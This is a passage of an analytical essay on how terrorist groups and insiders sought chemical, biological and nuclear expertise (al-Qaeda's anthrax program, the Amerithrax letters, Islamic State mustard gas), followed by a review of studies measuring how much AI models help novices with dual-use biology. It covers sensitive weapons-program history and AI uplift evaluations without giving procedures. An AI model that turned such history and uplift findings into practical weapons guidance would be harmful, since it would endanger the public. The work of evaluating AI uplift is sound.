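Unlike Aum, which used scientists it already had, al-Qaeda's leaders decided on the weapon first and then looked for someone to make it. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, a doctor and Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to the group's military chief, Muhammad Atef, about chemical and biological weapons. He thought that "looking for a specialist is the fastest, safest, and cheapest way". *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, quotes the message, which a journalist later found on a computer bought in Kabul.

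Zawahiri added that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only because its enemies kept worrying aloud about how simple they were to make. After years of failure, Asahara had instead concluded that the Americans had exaggerated the danger to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

Al-Qaeda's leaders gave the program the code name Yogurt and a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. They put it under Midhat Mursi al-Sayyid Umar, an Egyptian known as Abu Khabab. He had a degree in chemical engineering from Alexandria University and appears to have worked in Egypt's chemical weapons program before he left the country in 1987, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Midhat Mursi al-Sayyid ‘Umar* (2011). Harmouch's *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (2025) notes that Ali al-Bakri, who oversaw al-Qaeda's early chemical work, was also a university-trained chemist.

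Abu Khabab's main contribution was to conventional bombing. His students reportedly included Richard Reid, who tried to blow up an airliner with a bomb in his shoe, and Ahmed Ressam, who planned to attack Los Angeles airport. His chemical work went no further than gassing dogs on videotape, and Leitenberg objects to calling that chemical warfare. Abu Khabab complained of a lack of specialists and proposed recruiting students who could get into universities and gain access to the expertise he needed.

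Abu Khabab was also a difficult employee. Atef reprimanded him for taking too much money for a family trip to Egypt, keeping what was left over and refusing to hand in receipts. Abu Khabab also took a book from an al-Qaeda library without permission and would not give it back. He may have felt free to behave this way because the group could not easily replace him. The weapons program cost less than a used car, so arguments over small sums were probably inevitable.

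In 1999 Zawahiri recruited Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a microbiologist at a Pakistani government research council, for the anthrax work. Rauf had relevant expertise and a respectable job, and he could travel in Europe among other scientists. But he wrote to Zawahiri that he had obtained neither a dangerous strain nor vaccines, and he asked for more money. Zawahiri was unhappy with his results and attitude, and dismissed him in 2000.

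To find a replacement, Atef turned to Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks. Mohammed asked Hambali, a leader of the allied Southeast Asian group Jemaah Islamiya, who proposed a Malaysian named Yazid Sufaat. George Tenet, who headed the CIA at the time, writes that Sufaat had "impeccable extremist credentials" in the part of his memoir reprinted as Scoop's *Excerpt*. Sufaat had lent his apartment to two of the September 11 hijackers and had taken part in a campaign of church bombings in Indonesia.

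Sufaat's scientific credentials were a bachelor's degree from a university in California and service in the Malaysian army's medical corps, where Leitenberg says he tested blood and urine. Sufaat called himself the "CEO" of the anthrax program, but Leitenberg describes him as unqualified for microbiological work and says he achieved nothing.

Other accounts are far more alarming. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer, called the anthrax project "sophisticated" in a report published by Harvard's Belfer Center. The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald summarized him as saying that al-Qaeda had built a laboratory and acquired deadly strains before September 2001. Harmouch also says that Rauf and Sufaat obtained strains, but Leitenberg says the group never had one that could cause disease.

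Rauf's letters support Leitenberg's account of the first phase of the work. On the second phase, Harmouch mentions that Sufaat briefed al-Qaeda's leaders on anthrax work he described as successful. If the alarming accounts go back to that briefing, they depend on the word of Sufaat, who, like Endo, had good reason to report progress to his employers. An American government commission concluded in 2005 that the program was further along than intelligence agencies had first estimated. The commission may well be right, but its conclusion doesn't establish that al-Qaeda was close to a weapon.

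The invasion of Afghanistan did more than any arrest to stop the work. Sufaat had to abandon the laboratory in Kandahar and eventually reached Indonesia, where he asked a relative of Hambali's at a microbiology institute to help him start again, but the relative refused. An American airstrike killed Atef in November 2001, and in December Pakistan arrested Rauf and Malaysia arrested Sufaat. Pakistan released Rauf in 2003 for lack of evidence, and Malaysia released Sufaat in 2008, saying he had shown remorse.

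In a book written in 2020, Abu Muhammad al-Masri, a former deputy to Zawahiri, urged jihadist groups to place talented young people in elite universities and to work with scientists. Harmouch reasonably interprets this as renewed intent. His advice also suggests that al-Qaeda still had not solved the problem Abu Khabab raised in 1999.

### The nuclear scientist who met bin Laden

Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood had a stronger résumé than any of the biologists. He worked in Pakistan's nuclear program until 1999. The program fired him for his militant views, according to Peter Bergen's article in CTC Sentinel (2026), though other accounts say he resigned. He then founded a relief organization that worked in Afghanistan, and he met bin Laden there before September 2001. Bin Laden said he had nuclear material suitable for a weapon, and Mahmood showed him a sketch of how to build a bomb.

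Bergen thinks bin Laden's boast was almost certainly false and that al-Qaeda had probably bought radioactive waste. Harmouch reports that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s and that a test in Cyprus found it genuine. These accounts may be compatible, because genuine uranium can still be useless for a bomb if it hasn't been enriched.

Harmouch also argues that al-Qaeda might have acquired or built a workable nuclear device if the United States had not driven it out of Afghanistan. It seems very unlikely that al-Qaeda could have built one, because Mahmood could explain in general terms how a bomb works but could not supply the fissile material, which even Libya's government had failed to produce. His acquaintances in Pakistan's nuclear establishment may have been more dangerous than his sketch. Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, considered it "even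 possible" that American intelligence had prevented al-Qaeda from acquiring a Pakistani weapon.

Mahmood's organization also seems to have been interested in biology. Its house in Kabul contained articles on biological weapons and results of internet searches on anthrax vaccines. Even with such material, a nuclear scientist is a novice in microbiology. Leitenberg says that two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists offered Zawahiri advice on biological weapons, and that as far as anyone knows it was no use to him.

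### The Islamic State and its supposed experts

Saddam Hussein's government had run a large chemical weapons program, so a specialist should have been easy to find in Iraq. In late 2003, an insurgent network of former security officials and Saddam loyalists started looking for one. It recruited an older chemist and then a younger one, supplied them with chemicals through sympathetic businessmen, and asked them to make a nerve agent and mustard gas.

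Neither man produced what the network wanted, and Leitenberg calls both of them incompetent. The Iraq Survey Group, the CIA-led team investigating Saddam's weapons, broke up the network by June 2004. It described the threat as severe, but Leitenberg disagrees. The insurgents chose badly both times, even though they had served the government that employed Iraq's weapons scientists.

The Islamic State, which grew out of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, began with much greater advantages. Bergen notes that it had about 30,000 fighters, drew 40,000 recruits from around the Muslim world, and at one point taxed a population larger than New York City's. It also held Mosul, a large city with a university, where its staff could work without hiding from the police. In 2015 it made mustard gas. Leitenberg counts this as the first such success by a nonstate group since Aum made sarin about 22 years earlier.

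Officials and journalists gave several accounts of who did the work. Australia's foreign minister, Julie Bishop, said in 2015 that the group had recruited "highly technically trained professionals, including from the West". Others mentioned Chechens, Southeast Asians, and a few Iraqis who may have worked in Saddam's chemical program. Many reports named Abu Malik.

Leitenberg dismisses these reports as "muddled or spurious". Neither the Iraq Survey Group nor the United Nations inspectors who had studied Saddam's programs had any record of Abu Malik, though both might have missed a junior employee. According to Leitenberg, one French national was apparently responsible for the mustard gas.

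The Islamic State had poor results with chemical weapons. Private organizations counted 76 alleged chemical attacks by the group in Iraq and Syria up to October 2017, and attributed 17 of them to mustard gas. Investigators from the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and its joint mission with the United Nations verified only a handful of the mustard attacks. Many of the reports came from the Syrian government and the Islamic State, which both had an interest in exaggerating. Leitenberg found no reported deaths from the mustard gas. Bergen says it was weaker than the mustard gas armies used in the First World War, and concludes that the group never created an effective program.

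Islamic State probably had no team of experienced weapons makers, as sceptics argue. Such a team would probably have produced more than weak mustard gas in two years with a city and a large income at its disposal. The weak gas is not proof, however, because the group was at war with several armies, and even a capable chemist might have struggled in those conditions. Controlling Mosul may have mattered more than any individual recruit, because it gave the group space, money and freedom from interruption.

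The group does not seem to have gained much from Mosul's own scientists. It took a small amount of uranium from a physics laboratory at the university. But it never learned that two radioactive sources from a hospital were stored on the same campus, according to Leitenberg, and it made no attempt to get them. Somebody in Mosul must have known where they were, but an occupying force can't easily find out what laboratory staff choose not to mention.

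### The doctor arrested in Gujarat

In 2025 police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor who was carrying material suitable for making ricin, a plant poison. Bergen describes him as linked to Islamic State Khorasan, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. A court refused him bail in August 2026, according to *અમદાવાદ* (Chavda, 2026) in the newspaper Gujarat Samachar. The court noted that he had set up a laboratory at home and had traveled with an illegal pistol and cartridges. It reasoned that a doctor must have known how dangerous ricin was.

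These are still accusations. If they are true, the plot had an educated member who was willing to work and had a private place to do it, which is more than most terrorist cells have. But a medical degree teaches very little about making weapons. Bergen writes that ricin weapons in terrorists' hands were "almost invariably duds", and the two earlier plotters he mentions, in Britain in 2003 and in Germany in 2018, never used one. The doctor's profession also made him look more guilty in court. Because the laboratory was in his home, a single arrest deprived the plot of both its expert and its workplace.

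### Reaching, trusting and keeping an expert

A government can wait for scientists to come to it, as Iran did when Danilenko contacted its embassy. A secret group has to approach people, and anyone it approaches can go to the police. Suppose one suitable specialist in a thousand would agree to help, and one in a hundred of those who refuse would report the approach. A group asking strangers at random would need to ask about a thousand people to find one willing recruit. The chance that none of the other 999 would report it is

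0.99^999 ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. These figures are invented, and no sensible group would ask at random. But the calculation helps explain why al-Qaeda looked for biologists among its members' friends and relatives. That is much safer, but it limits the choice to whoever those friends and relatives happen to be. Hambali could offer a medical technician who was willing and a microbiologist who was not.

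Hardly any experts from state weapons programs are known to have joined terrorists, though some might have been able and willing to help. Leitenberg found no case in which people or materials from the biological programs of Russia, Israel, Iran, China, Iraq or South Africa had reached a terrorist group. Abu Khabab is an exception on the chemical side, if he really did work in Egypt's program. He seems to have joined an Egyptian militant group while still employed there, which would mean he was already a militant when al-Qaeda recruited him.

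Groups also had trouble finding ability and loyalty in the same person. Rauf was a microbiologist whose attitude annoyed Zawahiri, and Sufaat was a devoted militant with too little training. Al-Qaeda replaced Rauf with Sufaat, which made sense for avoiding betrayal but not for producing anthrax. Even Aum's system of shared guilt did not guarantee obedience. Shortly before the subway attack, a member assigned to prepare a biological attack on a Tokyo station quietly left out the agent.

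The demand for loyalty also puts experts in danger. Aum's leaders trusted so few people that senior members drove the trucks in its biological attacks, a job most governments would give to someone easier to replace. In April 1995, a man fatally stabbed Hideo Murai, a leader central to the weapons program, in public in Tokyo. In January 2006, a CIA drone fired on a house in Pakistan where Abu Khabab was thought to be, though he was apparently not there. A specialist in hiding also cannot easily consult colleagues or order supplies, so even one who survives may get very little done.

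One recruit is rarely enough. The Combating Terrorism Center's article on al-Qaeda's anthrax program argues that a group would need a team with several kinds of expertise, and each additional member is another person to find and trust. Even a group that stole a finished weapon would need someone with the skills to maintain and operate it, as *Liberation Tigers of Tamil Elam, Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda* (Maurus, Ortiz and Haytasingh, 2013) points out.

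It is hard to divide terrorist groups into those with experts and those without, because a group can have scientists but lack the particular skills it needs. At different times al-Qaeda could call on a chemical engineer, a microbiologist, a medical technician and a nuclear scientist, but it had no one who could do the particular work it wanted done. Counting its scientists would have greatly overstated its know-how. Bruce Ivins, the US government anthrax researcher whom the FBI held solely responsible for the letters that killed five Americans in 2001, had exactly the right specialism and did not need anyone to recruit him.

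## Insiders with access to weapons laboratories

Bruce Ivins, who had spent more than 20 years on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefense laboratory in Maryland, kept a flask of a dangerous anthrax strain, something al-Qaeda's microbiologist never obtained. Some insiders act alone, as the FBI concluded Ivins did, while others pass secrets to a state, as the physicist Klaus Fuchs did. Terrorists would presumably prefer an employee they had recruited or planted, but very few such cases are known for CBRN weapons.

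### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. At least 22 people caught anthrax and five died, including two postal workers and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. According to the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), ten thousand more took antibiotics as a precaution, and one mail-processing center stayed closed for over three years.

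The letters praised Allah and wished death on America, and for years investigators did not know whether a state, a terrorist group or an individual had sent them. They looked into more than 1,000 people. For a time they suspected Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the same laboratory, but later concluded that he had never had access to the right batch of spores. In 2007 genetic tests led them to the flask that Ivins had created and maintained. He died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing charges. In 2010 the Justice Department closed the case and said he had "acted alone".

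Much of the other evidence was circumstantial. Just before each mailing, Ivins had, unusually for him, worked alone in the laboratory late at night, and he could not give a good reason for it. His vaccine program was failing before the attacks and revived after them. The sender had used a mailbox about three hours' drive from Ivins's home, outside the Princeton office of a sorority that had obsessed him since college.

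The FBI asked a committee of scientists to review the laboratory work. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) confirmed which strain was in the letters and found the genetic results consistent with Ivins's flask as the source, but not proof of it. The same mutations could have arisen independently in another culture, and investigators had not explored that possibility rigorously. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) adds that the committee took no position on anyone's guilt and did not judge the police work. The Justice Department replied that science had supplied leads and the case rested on the investigation as a whole.

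That is a fair reply, but the investigation depended partly on ruling out everyone else who could have reached the flask. ProPublica's *Secret Reports* describes two security reviews of the site. The site's personnel lists included dozens of former employees, and new hires could work with deadly germs before anyone had checked their backgrounds. Such poor records make the process of elimination less convincing. Ivins still looks like by far the most likely culprit, because the flask, the late nights and the mailbox all point to him, though no jury ever heard the case.

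The committee also found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill the work had required, although the Justice Department had called Ivins one of very few anthrax researchers in the country able to do it. If an ordinary microbiologist could have done it, Ivins's job mainly gave him the strain and the equipment. But if it took decades of practice, most thieves could have done little with the same flask. We therefore can't tell from the case how much of the harm came from expertise and how much from access.

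The five deaths also do not show how many people such an insider could kill. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) argue that Ivins wanted to revive interest in anthrax and did not intend to kill many people. The first letters told the recipients to take penicillin, which supports this view, but the later ones told the senators "you die now".

### Trained people who act for themselves

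Ivins had unusual access, but other trained people had also used biological agents for reasons of their own. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus 1998), a survey later extended to the end of 2000, confirmed 180 cases in which people outside government used, acquired, threatened to use or showed interest in biological agents. The perpetrators had scientific or medical training in 23 cases, 16 of which involved a physician or a microbiologist with a doctorate. They had no known training in 36 cases, and in the other 121 it is unknown whether they had any.

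Trained people account for 39 percent of the cases where the perpetrators' background is known. But 91 of the 121 cases where it is unknown were anthrax threats, which Carus thinks probably involved no expertise. Counting those 91 as untrained lowers the trained share to about 15 percent. The higher figure is more useful for judging serious attempts, because writing a threatening letter takes no training. Of the 36 cases where the perpetrators were known to be untrained, only one involved the use of a biological agent, when a prisoner murdered a guard with HIV-infected blood.

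Seventeen of the 23 cases involving trained people were crimes with personal motives, and four were terrorism. In one of the crimes, Suzuki, a Japanese physician and bacteriologist, infected at least 66 people with typhoid and dysentery before police arrested him in 1966. Carus's survey excludes health workers who poison patients with biological agents that also serve as medicines. He thought there were a significant number of them, so the survey understates how often people misuse professional access.

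### Why organizations miss insiders

A panel of mostly psychiatrists later concluded that Ivins should never have been allowed to work with anthrax. According to CBS News' *Panel*, it found that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him from a security clearance when the laboratory hired him in 1980. He left that history off his medical forms. He did name a psychiatrist he had seen, but background investigators never interviewed her. In his last months at work, many colleagues saw that he was deteriorating but did not report it. The panel, however, had the benefit of hindsight. Most people with psychiatric problems harm no one, so a rule strict enough to exclude Ivins would also have excluded many reliable scientists.

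Bunn and Sagan compared insider cases from armies, banks, casinos and nuclear plants, and found failures like these in many kinds of organization. Institutions that think of their staff as an elite tend to assume that disloyalty happens elsewhere. In 1984 Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, refused to remove Sikh bodyguards from her house after ordering a crackdown on Sikh separatists. She thought removing them would damage her reputation for secularism, and two of them killed her. Managers also put too much faith in background checks, which cannot detect someone who turns to crime years after being hired.

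Reporting a colleague is also inconvenient. US Army officers heard Major Nidal Hasan defend suicide bombers, but he was about to move to another base, where others would be responsible for him, and his written evaluations stayed positive. In 2009 he shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas.

One study that Bunn and Sagan cite found that 97 percent of insiders who sabotaged computer systems had already worried a supervisor or coworker. Because the study started from known saboteurs, it didn't measure how many harmless employees also worry their coworkers. In most workplaces these employees must far outnumber saboteurs, which makes saboteurs harder to identify from coworkers' worries than the 97 percent figure suggests.

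Poor security of this kind is much more useful to an insider who already wants to act than to an outside group, which still has to find such an insider.

### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs had been a Communist agitator in Germany before he fled to Britain in 1933, according to the National Archives' *ID card for Klaus Fuchs*. *What's the Context?* (2020), by British government historians, recounts that he was cleared to work on the British atomic project in 1941. The next year he volunteered his services to the Soviet Union. In 1943 he went to the United States to work on the Manhattan Project, so the Soviets already had their source when he gained his best access, which they could hardly have planned. Similarly, Khan got his best access in the Netherlands after he had written to Pakistan.

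Two Soviet intelligence services ran Fuchs through case officers and go-betweens in Britain and the United States until 1949. By then he headed theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research center. American codebreakers had intercepted Soviet messages that pointed to him, but British investigators found no evidence of spying themselves. He was sentenced to 14 years in 1950, and the National Archives notes that his conviction rested solely on his confession.

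Fuchs gave the Soviets detailed information about the bomb, but he could not help their engineers in person as they tried to build one. The Soviets had physicists who could work from his papers without him, whereas a small group would have no such experts.

### The Rajneeshees

In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious cult in Oregon, contaminated restaurant salad bars with bacteria that cause food poisoning. Carus reports that a nurse, Ma Anand Puja, created the cult's biological program and relied on a trained laboratory technician to grow the bacteria.

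Puja is better described as an educated member of the cult, like the graduates who worked for Aum Shinrikyo, than as an insider. She had professional training and ran a laboratory, but the laboratory belonged to the cult, and she was doing what its leaders wanted. The distinction depends on whose trust the person abuses. If Puja had taken a job at a hospital laboratory to supply the cult, she would have been a planted insider, even though her skills were the same.

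An insider also has an employer who might intervene. Ivins's employer could have checked his history or suspended him, while Puja had no outside supervisor. Public health investigators failed to find the cause of the outbreak, and an Oregon official blamed restaurant workers' hygiene. Police had no credible evidence of deliberate contamination until a year later, after the cult had fallen apart and former members began to talk.

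A nurse and a technician were enough because the cult wanted only to make people ill. It rejected a more dangerous germ because it feared the outbreak would attract too much attention. Aum's virologist, Seiichi Endo, had more training than either of them, but he attempted a much harder task and failed.

### Insiders who work for an outside group

Al-Qaeda's microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, is probably the closest a terrorist group has come to recruiting a CBRN insider, but he did not obtain a dangerous strain through his government research job.

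Two private murders came closer to what a terrorist group would want. Carus describes how, in 1910, a physician killed Patrick O'Brien de Lacy's brother-in-law for him, using a toxin the physician had obtained from a Russian research laboratory. In 1933, Benoyendra Chandra Pandey had his brother murdered with plague bacteria that a doctor had grown for him. Both plotters lacked the skills and found a doctor willing to help. But each wanted to kill only one person, which is a far smaller job than a mass-casualty attack, and each needed only one corrupt doctor.

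The nuclear industry has had more serious cases, though none produced a weapon. In 1982 Rodney Wilkinson, an insider at South Africa's Koeberg nuclear plant, set off explosives on a reactor, working with the African National Congress, which was fighting apartheid. The plant was not yet operating, and Bunn and Sagan think he meant to send a message rather than spread radioactivity. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, and Yemen later arrested him over alleged involvement with al-Qaeda. He had told coworkers to look out if a holy war came, and apparently none of them reported it. There is no sign that al-Qaeda had sent him there or that he misused his access.

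Theft is the most worrying nuclear example. Bunn and Sagan found that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a trusted longtime employee, stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant. In 1998 a group of insiders at a Russian weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms, potentially enough for a bomb. Bunn and Sagan mention no terrorist group behind either case, and an insider who steals uranium would still have to make contact with a group that wants it.

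Al-Qaeda did recruit insiders for other purposes. Serving members of Pakistan's military worked with it on at least two attempts to assassinate President Pervez Musharraf. It is alarming that a terrorist group had willing helpers inside a nuclear-armed military, but these helpers had access only to the president, not to warheads.

Some cases have probably stayed secret. Nuclear operators routinely share reports of safety accidents, but Bunn and Sagan found no comparable system for security incidents. An employer that dismissed a planted technician might never tell anyone. A successful attack with an insider's help is less likely to have gone unnoticed, though the Rajneeshee attack looked like an accidental outbreak for a year.

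### Access, intent and a way to make contact

A group looking for an ordinary expert can consider anyone with the right training. To get an insider, it needs someone who also holds a particular job, is willing to misuse it, and can be reached without alerting the police. Suppose again, purely for illustration, that one specialist in a thousand would help. The chance that a laboratory with 100 staff employs at least one such person is

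1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095

or about one in ten. Nine such laboratories out of ten would have nobody to recruit, however skillfully the group went about it. Where there was somebody, the group would still have to work out who it was.

An insider who is willing to misuse their access may also be unwilling to help a particular group. If the FBI was right, Ivins had the access and was prepared to use it, but he wanted to save an American vaccine program and had no sympathy for al-Qaeda. Al-Qaeda could have known who he was and where to find him and still got no help from him.

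Fuchs and Khan made contact by volunteering, which is much easier when the recipient is a government. Khan could write to a prime minister. A terrorist group in hiding has no public address, and a scientist who tried to find the group would risk meeting an undercover officer instead. The group would also worry that the scientist was an undercover officer.

Coercion can make an unwilling insider help, at least briefly. In 2004, thieves in Northern Ireland kidnapped the families of two bank managers and made the managers help them steal £26 million. A court later acquitted one of the managers of taking part in the plot. Such threats might work for a one-night robbery, but they are much less suited to obtaining know-how, because a frightened scientist would have to teach or work for months and could make deliberate mistakes that the group would not recognize. Stalin's government did obtain know-how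 from its German specialists this way, but it had prison camps and its own physicists, who could recognize such mistakes.

A group could also plant one of its own members. That person would have to qualify, find a job at the right laboratory, pass the checks and wait for useful access, all without losing interest in the cause. Abu Khabab's plan to send students to universities would have required the same patience, and the students might have come to prefer the career, as many of Yugoslavia's students did.

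## How an AI model compares with a hired expert

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a recruited expert as the benchmark for one of its safety thresholds. In the system card it published with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic considered whether a well-funded team could use the model to create a new chemical or biological weapon without "recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists". It concluded that the model could not yet replace such a specialist.

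A model well below world-leading level might still have advised al-Qaeda better than anyone it hired, because the group never found even a competent microbiologist who was both loyal and productive. But experts do more than advise, and Schaab was useful to Iraq largely because he could make things.

### Novices on written tests

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave hard biology problems to people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through written questions for two months, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds, typically did one coding task each, with or without models. The main models were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet,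 with Claude Opus 4 added halfway through.

Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, with a 95 percent range from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer and not the share of right answers. For a control group that was right about 5 percent of the time, it implies:

(0.05 / 0.95) × 4.16 ≈ 0.22, and 0.22 / 1.22 ≈ 0.18

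The share of right answers therefore rose by a factor of about three and a half, from 5 percent to nearly 18 percent, which is still a very large effect.

Four of the tests had scores from human experts, and novices with models beat the experts on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, novices with models scored 27.7 percent and experts scored 22.2 percent. Experts did better on a molecular biology test, scoring 32.5 percent to the novices' 25.3 percent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices could take up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. But extra time can't explain much of the novices' success, because novices without models scored 5.1 percent on the virology test.

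The models often did better alone. On the molecular biology test, a model by itself scored 49.2 percent, so novices would have nearly doubled their score by copying its answers. Models have improved since, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent on an updated version of the virology test.

Models did not help on one task, a long virology exercise for which Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key published paper. People without models scored 58 percent, and people with them scored 53 percent. The researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result deserves some caution. But it suggests that much of a model's value on the other tasks came from finding the right source, which a helpful colleague could also have done.

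A larger study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon. In it, 527 non-experts wrote plans for hypothetical attacks, using either a search engine or an unreleased Amazon model. Most had taken at least one college course in the relevant science but had not finished a degree in it. Specialists rated the plans without knowing which were written with the model.

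Only the radiological plans improved enough to meet Amazon's definition of material uplift, which required a statistically significant gain of at least 10 percent of the rating scale. The biological plans improved least. In chemistry, the raters judged the model's instruction to be expert-level in 69 percent of the assisted plans, yet those plans were not materially better than plans people wrote with a search engine. Amazon added safeguards before release, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold when retested.

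### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which the nonprofit Active Site tested whether models help people do the physical work. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The five tasks together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used safe substitutes. Participants received no protocols or human advice, and chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

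Four people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6 percent). The models helped most clearly with growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others. That difference fell just short of statistical significance but was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked across the tasks, more people reached the stage with models than without them.

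Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so a model could make success slightly less likely or more than twice as likely.

The trial was too small to settle the matter, because so few people finished. If a model raised everyone's chance of passing each of five steps from 50 percent to 60, the expected number of people in a group of 77 who passed all five would be:

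77 × 0.5^5 ≈ 2.4 without the model, and 77 × 0.6^5 ≈ 6.0 with it

Chance could easily hide a gap of three or four people between the groups. The trial's researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group to finish. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their forecasts were lower, at 12 and 27 percent, but still far too high. A co-author of the trial, writing for the AI evaluation organization METR (2026), reported that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result.

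In an earlier and much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used the internet alone. Three people in the o1 group succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one in the other group. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would still occur by chance about one time in four.

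After a second attempt, the model group had four successes. The paper reports three for the other group, but the attempts it describes add up to two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so neither group worked entirely without human advice. The researchers' observations from the pilot are more useful than its numbers.

### Why the tests and the laboratory disagree

Novices in the two large biology studies, Zhang's and Active Site's, used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so better models don't explain the difference in results. Active Site added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out late in the trial. Los Alamos used an older model and got a more encouraging result on an easier task.

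Part of the explanation is that a written question comes from someone who knows the field and has already done some of the expert's work by identifying the problem and putting it in technical language. A novice looking at a dish of dying cells has to notice that something is wrong and describe it before a model can help. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices also fail to recognize wrong answers or think of the right follow-up questions.

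Some of the skills are also easier to show than to describe. Both groups at Active Site rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. At Los Alamos, the researchers first tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound. Its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have, and volunteers found the model distracting. The o1 model seemed to fix the red-button problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

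Tacit knowledge explains less than one might expect, though. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which was thought to be hard to learn without a teacher because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Assembling pieces of DNA was more difficult, and the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for it. Hands-on skill would not have helped much with those errors.

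The participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty percent of those with models never uploaded a photograph for analysis. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not have changed much.

These findings concern mid-2025 models, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, according to METR's article. A model that makes fewer errors in DNA assembly might produce a different result. Yet in September 2026 the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still cited Active Site's trial for the effect of models on laboratory work. Current models could teach novices considerably better than the trial suggests, but nobody has shown this at a laboratory bench.

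### Trained scientists

Anthropic's 2026 studies mostly tested people with doctorates, generally using versions of its models without the usual safeguards. In April, Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult, published virology procedure. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would have ruined the work. The 12 biologists using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and the ten using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet, but nobody produced a protocol that would have worked.

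Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical failures in five runs without a biologist. That is a small sample, but the scientists seem to have added little to what the model could write by itself on this task.

Two later exercises compared generalists with specialists. Each paired biologists with people skilled at using AI and asked them to plan a defense against an imaginary crop disease. In June, Anthropic reported that two of three generalist teams using Claude Mythos 5 outscored all three specialist teams, which included two world-leading experts. The teams finished their plans in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. In September, with Mythos 5.1, two specialist teams scored slightly higher than three generalist teams, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from which teams.

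Based on the June result, Anthropic thinks the model may have canceled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but Anthropic reports no results from teams working without the model, so we don't know how large that advantage was. With five or six teams in each exercise, one unusually good team could also change the ranking. In September, the specialists did notice a problem that the model had not flagged, a tradeoff between resistance genes.

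Anthropic also asks experts to rate its models on a scale from 0 to 4, where 3 means roughly as useful as consulting a knowledgeable specialist and 4 means as useful as consulting a world-leading one. The biologists' median rating for Mythos 5.1 was 2, which means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighboring fields. Two chemists rated the model on a par with a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. In an outside review, MCNAIR objected that Anthropic's conclusion may depend on fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemistry. This is a good objection, because the three chemists disagreed so much that it is hard to infer from their ratings how other chemists would rate the model.

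### Point by point

A hired expert and a model differ in many ways that these trials did not measure. The table lists the main differences, using the trials where they apply and the historical cases elsewhere.

| | Hired expert | AI model in late 2026 | Which is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of knowledge | Usually one specialty | Many fields, with uneven accuracy | Model |
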